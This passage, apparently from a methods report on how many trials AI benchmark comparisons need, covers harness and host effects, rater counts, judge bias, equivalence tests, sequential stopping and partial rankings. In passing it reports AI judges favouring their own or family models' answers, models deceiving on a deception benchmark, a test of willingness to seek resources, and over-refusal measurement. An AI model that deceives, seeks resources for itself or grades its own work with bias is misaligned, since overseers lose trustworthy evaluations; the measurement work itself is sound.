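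These bounds are deliberately pessimistic. Assuming that the missing trials resemble the counted ones gives a narrower range, but that assumption is often false. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of AI judges, found that in one task, one judge declined a quarter of the items and another declined none. Rewording the request could also change whether a judge answered. The study therefore reports worst-case bounds, which are wide where refusals are common.

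### Harnesses and hosts

Even when a model completes every run, the software around it can bias its score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing this software, called a harness or scaffold, moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. For comparison, the 95% margin of error for a score on 500 independent tasks is at most 4.4 points.

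An open-weight model's score also depends on which host runs it. Epoch ran several of these models through different hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs for each host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on some hosts and below 40% on others. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or cut-off answers.

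Part of this difference comes from the scoring rule. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, because it wanted to measure the hosts' reliability. It normally clears such errors before publishing a model's score. An evaluator who did not clear them could easily blame the model for the host's errors.

Hosts had noticeably more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the more established Qwen3. A ranking published soon after an open-weight model's release may therefore place it too low, especially against models hosted by their own providers.

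Some changes of setup matter less. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much.

### Harness effect or luck?

Comparisons between harnesses also need enough trials, and many rely on a single run of each. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with nine harnesses spanned 29.8 points, while the top thirty submissions spanned only 8.8. But different teams made these submissions at different times, so the harness may not explain the whole range. Even repeat submissions with nominally the same model and harness typically differed by about 5 points.

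In a more controlled comparison, Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, the same as running the test again. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found small harness effects for three models in three harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, and the model explained 2.7%.

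The exceptions matter for rankings because they affected only some models. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode harness than in the other two. Liu and Han link this gap to answers that reached the length limit, which OpenCode did not continue. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

Changing the harness reversed the order of two models from different providers. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved an average of 25 of the 45 hard tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 20.5. In OpenCode, HY4-Preview averaged 22.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27. With so few tasks, some of the reversal may be luck. Still, running every model in the same harness does not make a comparison neutral, because that harness may suit one model better than another.

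### Three models in 612 configurations

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested how much ordinary choices of settings could change a ranking of models. They ran three small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five alignment-related benchmarks. They varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, which gave 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings.

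For each pair of models, they counted the settings that reversed the pair's more common order. The table shows the least stable pair on each benchmark and how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | Settings | Settings with the less common order | Orders that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 23 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | 48 | 21 (44%) | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 17 (35%) | 5 of 6 |
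| XSTest | 48 | 14 (29%) | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 3 (25%) | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, an evaluator could have produced any order of the three models by choosing the settings. Even without the most random setting, five of the six orders were possible.

These counts include reversals of any size. Each score came from about 295 questions, so many may involve gaps too small to be statistically significant. Some reversals came from switching between two measurements, one based on the model's written answer and the other on the probabilities it gave to fixed options. On TruthfulQA, the order never changed when scores used probabilities, but for one pair it reversed in 36% of the settings that used written answers. The models are small and fairly old, so the percentages may not apply to current leading models.

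The software package can also change a model's score. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Each package presented and scored the possible answers in its own way.

### How many people should rate each item?

Some tests, such as those for offensive language, have no answer key and rely on human ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated such tests using patterns from real datasets. They compared a nearly perfect model with a slightly distorted version of it and found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures.

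One of these measures was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and the human average. With 1,000 items, detecting the difference between the models took at least 25 ratings per item. For a fixed total number of ratings, using up to 100 per item could work better than adding items. With only a few raters, the human average for each item is imprecise, and the error this adds to both models' scores makes the difference between them harder to see. When the researchers instead counted which model came closer on each item, adding items helped more.

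*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports, based on later simulations at Google, that one to five ratings per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. However, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator divides them well, far fewer than the 25,000 in the earlier example. Neither total is a general minimum, because the later simulations used categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic" instead of a numerical scale, and the number needed also depends on the measure and on how different the models are.

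### Judges that favour their own family

AI judges are cheaper, but they can favour particular models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 medical questions and rank all the answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26).

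GPT-5.6 Sol showed the strongest bias toward its own answers, ranking them 2.94 positions higher than the other judges did (an average of about 1.7, compared with about 4.7). Sol came fourth when all eight judges counted equally, but would come fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if each model's ranking of itself were left out. This comparison shows how far a judge departs from the other judges, but not whether it is wrong, because doctors had not finished checking which answers were better.

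An AI judge may also favour models from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of open-weight models, with no model judging its own answers. Judges gave models from their own family 6.7 points more support than judges from other families gave those models. The researchers also found that eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard scored by an AI judge, were smaller than that.

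The effect can be larger when the same model both writes and scores the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write and score tests of translation from four less widely used languages. Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked itself first. The bias was much smaller for translations from English.

Judges differ in whether and how much they favour their own answers, so evaluators can't correct for favouritism by subtracting a standard amount. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed almost no bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own families. Its comparisons between models stayed stable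 across grading methods, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

### When bias exceeds sampling error

For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error from n independent trials is about 98/√n percentage points. A bias of b points therefore exceeds the margin of error once n is greater than (98/b)².

| What changed | Shift in points | Trials at which the margin of error is the same size |
|---|---|---|
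| Judge from the same family (Awuni and colleagues) | 6.7 | 214 |
| Harness, GPT-5 (Epoch AI) | Up to 11 | 79 |
| Harness, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Liu and Han) | 14 | 49 |
| Harness, Kimi K2 Thinking (Epoch AI) | Up to 15 | 43 |
| Software package, BBQ (Li and colleagues) | Up to 22.7 | 19 |
| Host, GLM-4.6 (Epoch AI) | About 40 | 6 |

These are mostly large or maximum shifts. A 2-point harness effect, compatible with most of Liu and Han's results, would exceed the margin of error only after about 2,400 trials.

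A change in conditions that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. If it shifts some scores more than others, the evaluator needs to test the models on more harnesses. For example, if the gap between two models varies across harnesses with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the measured gap can't fall below 5 points with one randomly chosen harness, or 2.5 points with four, however many trials the evaluator runs.

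## Is there a defensible minimum number of trials?

Some researchers recommend a minimum size for evaluations, but their recommendations vary widely. One paper calculates that nine runs are enough, another suggests 100 tasks, and Miller advises at least 1,000 questions. The recommendations differ mostly because they are meant to achieve different things.

### What the published thresholds measure

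The figure of nine runs comes from *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), which studied how much a system's score varies by chance. It tested both models and reasoning strategies (methods of getting a model to work through a problem in steps). Each run covered a full set of 50 to 109 tasks, so nine runs meant at least 450 trials.

They first calculated that a test struggles to detect a 5-point difference once a system's standard deviation between runs exceeds 2.1 points. They then assumed that a moderately noisy system has a standard deviation of 4 points, and calculated that nine runs would usually show that this is above 2.1. Nine runs are therefore enough to show that a system is noisy, but not enough to reliably detect a 5-point difference between two such systems. With a standard deviation of 4 points, nine runs of each system would detect that difference about 70%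 of the time, and reaching 90% would take about 15 runs of each.

Potatmitis and colleagues used 30 runs, which is plenty for that purpose. The typical 95% interval shrank from about 5 points wide with three runs to less than 2 with 30. These intervals measure variation across repeat runs on the same tasks, though, and are little guide to results on other tasks.

*BUDGETBENCH* (Rao and Jaggi, 2026) compares ways of fitting a long history into a limited prompt. It suggests 30 to 50 tasks for a coarse comparison and at least 100 per kind of task for a ranking. This is partly because one task moves the score by 11 points when there are nine tasks, but by only 1 point when there are 100. That 1-point step is still much smaller than the minimum detectable difference, which is about 12 points if two methods disagree on 20 of 100 shared tasks. A hundred tasks can therefore rank methods only if their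 scores are far apart.

The thresholds in *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) address a different problem. Its leaderboard ranks models that forecast things like river flow and air quality, scoring them as new data arrive. Models join at different times, so a newcomer may have been scored on an easier period than its rivals. The leaderboard therefore compares two models only on forecasts that both made. A pair needs at least 30 shared forecasting tasks from five datasets, spread over at least seven days. A model stays *provisional* until it has met this standard with three opponents and a chain of such comparisons links it to the main group.

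These rules make comparisons fairer, but they don't show that a difference is real. If two equally good models competed on 30 independent tasks, one or the other would win at least 19 about a fifth of the time. Wen and colleagues point out that their win rates are not significance tests. In their latest overall ranking, Chronos-2 came first with a score of 0.671 and TiRex second with 0.668.

The same number of tasks can give very different precision, even for one kind of claim. Kaplan used his 30 questions about self-interest to measure whether further training had changed a model's willingness to seek resources for itself. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, it gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a change as small as about 3 points. With reasoning off, its answers varied more, and the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 8 points. For Llama 3.1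 8B, it was 8 to 11 points. Detecting a 5-point change in these noisier cases would have taken 50 to 140 questions.

A few minimums hold for every pair of models, such as the four trials per model for Fisher's exact test and the six disagreements for an exact paired test. But an evaluation that barely meets them will miss almost every real difference. A fixed difference is easier to defend than a fixed number of trials. The evaluator decides the smallest difference that matters, then calculates how many trials are needed to detect it.

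### Picking the best model

Someone who needs only one model doesn't need a full ranking. Statisticians have studied how to pick the best option since the 1950s, when they wanted to know which grain gave the highest yield or which drug worked best. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) describes what was probably the first method, which Robert Bechhofer published in 1954.

Bechhofer's method starts with an *indifference margin*, a difference fixed in advance as too small to matter. The evaluator gives every model the same number of trials and picks the one with the highest score, without a significance test. The number of trials per model is

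n = 2h²σ²/δ²

where δ is the margin and σ² is the variance of a single trial, which is at most 0.25 for trials that end in success or failure. The value of h depends on the number of models and on how sure the evaluator wants to be. For four models and 95% confidence it is about 2.06.

With a margin of 10 points, this gives 2 × 2.06² × 0.25/0.01, or 213 trials per model. If the best model leads every other by at least 10 points, the evaluator has at least a 95% chance of picking it. If its lead is smaller, there is still at least a 95% chance of picking a model within 10 points of the best. (According to Hong and colleagues, some later methods don't give this second guarantee.)

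Separating two models with rates of 50% and 60% in a significance test takes 385 trials each, for only 80% power. Picking the best of four takes fewer because it fails only when the wrong model scores highest by chance, while a significance test also fails when the right model's lead is too small. Adding more models makes little difference to the number of trials per model needed to pick the best, which is 293 for ten models, but the number needed to rank them all in order rises steeply.

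The method requires a margin. *On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (2017) explains that if two models are exactly equal, more trials never make it easier to pick the "right" one. The formula also assumes independent trials. Giving all the models the same tasks usually lowers the number of trials needed, as pairing does in other comparisons.

Claiming that the leader is the best model takes more evidence than picking it, because the leader has to beat every rival by a statistically significant margin. About 545 trials per model give an 80% chance of showing this if the leader is truly 10 points better than three equal rivals and rates are near 50%. The claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because when several models are equally good, luck is less likely to put one significantly ahead of all the others than to produce a significant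 difference between a single pair.

Evaluators can also use an indifference margin to make a test stricter. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every MMLU answer as independent, they had 570,000 answers per model and could separate all 15 models, even those with very close scores. With that many answers, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. When they instead tested whether one model was better than another by more than 2 points, the rank intervals overlapped.

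### When can two models be called tied?

Model A succeeded in 30 of 50 trials and model B in 35 of 50. These results don't establish which model is better, but they are far from showing that the two are equally good. The 90% interval for the difference runs from A being 6 percentage points better to B being 26 points better.

An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin. The models count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction, which means the whole 90% interval for the difference must lie inside the margin. Kaplan explains that the interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the test checks each end separately at the 5% level.

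Showing that two models are equivalent takes at least as many trials as showing that they differ. If both models succeed about half the time and equivalence means a difference of less than 5 points, then with fewer than about 540 trials per model, the confidence interval for the difference is too wide to fit within that margin, even if their scores are identical. An 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about 1,700 trials per model if their true success rates are equal, and about 3,400 if they differ by 2 points.

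Rao and Jaggi recommend choosing the margin in advance, and their results show why caution makes sense. On 50 tasks with a small model, they could not detect a difference between selecting relevant passages and including the full text, but they declined to call the two methods equivalent. With a stronger model, the full text scored higher, though that result was also inconclusive.

When there is no agreed margin, an evaluator can follow Kaplan and report the smallest margin that the data support. For models A and B, that margin is 26 points, which is clearly too large to call them tied.

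The margin also has to suit the behaviour. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in four of 120 responses to one type of task and GPT-5.5 in three. If the responses were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +4 points, so the models would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. But 5 points is more than either model's rate of deception, so two models could pass even if one deceived twice as often as the other.

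### Stopping when the order looks clear

Evaluators who stop as soon as the order looks clear, to save money on trials, are more likely to rank one model above another when the two are equally good. Checking the results at five evenly spaced points raises this false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%, and checking at ten raises it to about 19%.

The problem is worse for rankings. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their rank intervals 200 times as the results arrived. The intervals had a nominal error rate of 5%, but at least one was wrong in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

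One solution is to plan a few looks at the results in advance and use a stricter threshold at each look. With five planned looks, a common design requires a gap of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. This raises the maximum number of trials by about 23%, but the evaluation will often stop well before the maximum.

Other methods let the evaluator check the results after every task. The one that Khosravi and Huo use works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who, on each task, bets half of their money that A will outscore B. The money grows by half if A wins, shrinks by half if B wins, and stays the same if they tie. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair at best, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. The evaluator can therefore check as often as they like and conclude that A is better if the money reaches that level.

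This freedom requires more trials. If A wins every task on which the models disagree, the gambler needs eight wins to reach the target (1.5⁸ is about 26), while an exact test of the same one-sided claim, done once at a planned time, needs five. The best stake depends on the true gap, which is unknown, so the actual method averages the results of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%.

To rank several models, the method starts with every possible order, including ties. It discards an order when bets that should fail if that order were true have done too well, and it reports only what the remaining orders agree on. With eight models there are 545,835 orders to check, so ranking more models requires a shortcut.

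Kotawala found that protection against continuous checking roughly doubled the number of tasks needed. Khosravi and Huo report a much smaller effect. When they looked only once, halfway through the task bank, their method confirmed about as many differences as the best one-look method. This is probably because they mainly want to know the models' scores on the bank itself, and uncertainty about those scores disappears once the models have attempted every task. Their method can also save trials by letting an evaluator stop testing a model as soon as it is clear whether, say, it belongs in the top three.

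The method has conditions that many leaderboards don't meet. The evaluator must fix the set of models in advance, but public leaderboards keep adding new ones. The evaluator must also present tasks from a fixed bank in random order and can't choose later tasks based on earlier results.

Shared sources are a problem here too. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read price charts, uses a betting method that stays valid even if the evaluator stops because "the run looked done". But randomizing the order of trials does not make related trials independent, so the paper treats whole episodes as the unit of evidence when it applies the method to its results.

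### A choice and a claim

Suppose a company has to choose between models A and B today, and they cost the same. B's lead isn't statistically significant, but it would be odd to choose A for that reason. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton argued that decision-makers should choose the medical treatment with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. In his view, uncertainty matters only for deciding whether to collect more data. A blog post, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, calls the paper "notorious", so not everyone was persuaded.

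The numbers for A and B support him. Under the assumptions that gave B an 85% chance of being better, the company's success rate would average 0.7 percentage points lower if it chose B than if it always chose the better model. If it chose A, the rate would average about 10 points lower.

The same figure shows the most that further testing could gain. Even perfect information would raise the success rate by only 0.7 points on average, or about 70 more successes in 10,000 tasks. If those successes are worth less than the extra trials would cost, the company should stop testing and use B.

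The company may still have reason to choose A. If it already uses A, switching may cost more than the company is likely to gain. It may also have other evidence that A is better, or B's occasional failures may do more harm. And if B came top of a long list, luck probably raised its score, so the company should expect a smaller advantage than the scores suggest. None of these reasons depends on whether the difference is significant.

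A published ranking is different because it is a factual claim. Readers will repeat that B is second and A third without mentioning that each had 50 trials, and journalists may present the ranking as a statement about the two providers. A publisher's mistake can affect many people who had no part in deciding how much evidence was enough, whereas a company that chooses the wrong model bears most of the consequences itself and can change its mind.

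Publishing a ranking can still be reasonable when the differences in scores are not statistically significant. The order of the scores is often the best available guess, and hiding it would make it harder for buyers to choose. Readers can also sort the scores themselves.

A buyer can choose the model with the highest score without anyone declaring it to be first. The publisher should therefore always give the scores and their intervals, along with an interval for the difference in score between any two models it discusses, and should rank models only where the data support the order.

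### Between a full order and no order

A publisher can report a partial ranking in several ways, such as giving rank intervals or saying that a model is in the top three without giving its exact position.

Khosravi and Huo also sort models into tiers. A model goes in the first tier if no other model is significantly better, in the second if the only significantly better models are in the first, and so on. In the example of four fictional models tested for cheating, Ash and Birch are in the first tier and Cedar and Elm are in the second. Cedar is in the second tier because it is significantly worse than Ash, even though it is not significantly worse than Birch. But most readers will assume that every model in the first tier is better than every model in the second, so a publisher who uses tiers has to explain them.

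Calling a group of models "tied" is an even stronger claim, and the publisher should first show that every pair in the group is equivalent. Testing only neighbours isn't enough, because A could be within 5 points of B, and B within 5 points of C, while A and C are nearly 10 points apart.

It is useful to label new models as provisional. Wen and colleagues leave out missing comparisons instead of counting them as ties, and they show how many opponents, tasks, datasets and days each result covers. A leaderboard for language models could do the same and also keep a model provisional until, for example, its rank interval covers no more than three positions.

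### From a claim to a number

The evaluator can work out the number of trials in five steps:

1. Write down the claim and the unit it depends on. A claim about two models depends on tasks or sources, and a claim about a family depends on models.
2. Choose the smallest difference that would change a decision.
3. Calculate the number of independent trials, then multiply it by the design effect. If some trials are likely to be lost, divide by the share that should remain.
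4. Before the first trial, fix the rules for excluding trials and for stopping.
5. If the total is too expensive, make a weaker claim that the budget can support.

Suppose an evaluator wants to pick the best of four models with a 10-point margin, which takes 213 independent trials per model. If shared sources produce a design effect of 2, the requirement doubles to 426. If one trial in ten is also likely to fail, the evaluator should plan 474. The extra trials make up for the lost precision, but they don't remove any bias from excluding the failed ones.

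The table gives approximate minimums for common claims. Except in the first and last rows, they are for success rates near 50% and independent trials, with each model attempting its own tasks. Tests of a difference use a 5% false-positive rate, and power is 80% unless the table lists another value. Halving the difference or margin roughly quadruples these minimums.

| Claim | Unit to count | Assumptions | Approximate minimum |
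|---|---|---|---|
| A behaviour exists | Verified examples | Someone has checked that the example is genuine | 1 example; 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time |
| Two models differ | Independent tasks | True gap of 10 points | 385 per model, or 155 shared tasks if the models disagree on 20% of them |
| Two models are equivalent | Independent tasks | Equal true rates, margin of 10 points | 430 per model |
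| The chosen model is within 10 points of the best of four | Independent tasks | 95% confidence, no significance test | 213 per model |
| One model is the best of four | Independent tasks | Leader 10 points ahead of three equal rivals | 545 per model |
| Four models have a particular order | Independent tasks | 10 points between neighbours, Bonferroni correction for all six pairs | 820 per model |
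| Two families differ | Models | Tested models are representative of their families | 4 per family for a significant result to be possible; 14 per family for a gap and spread like those in the death-room game |
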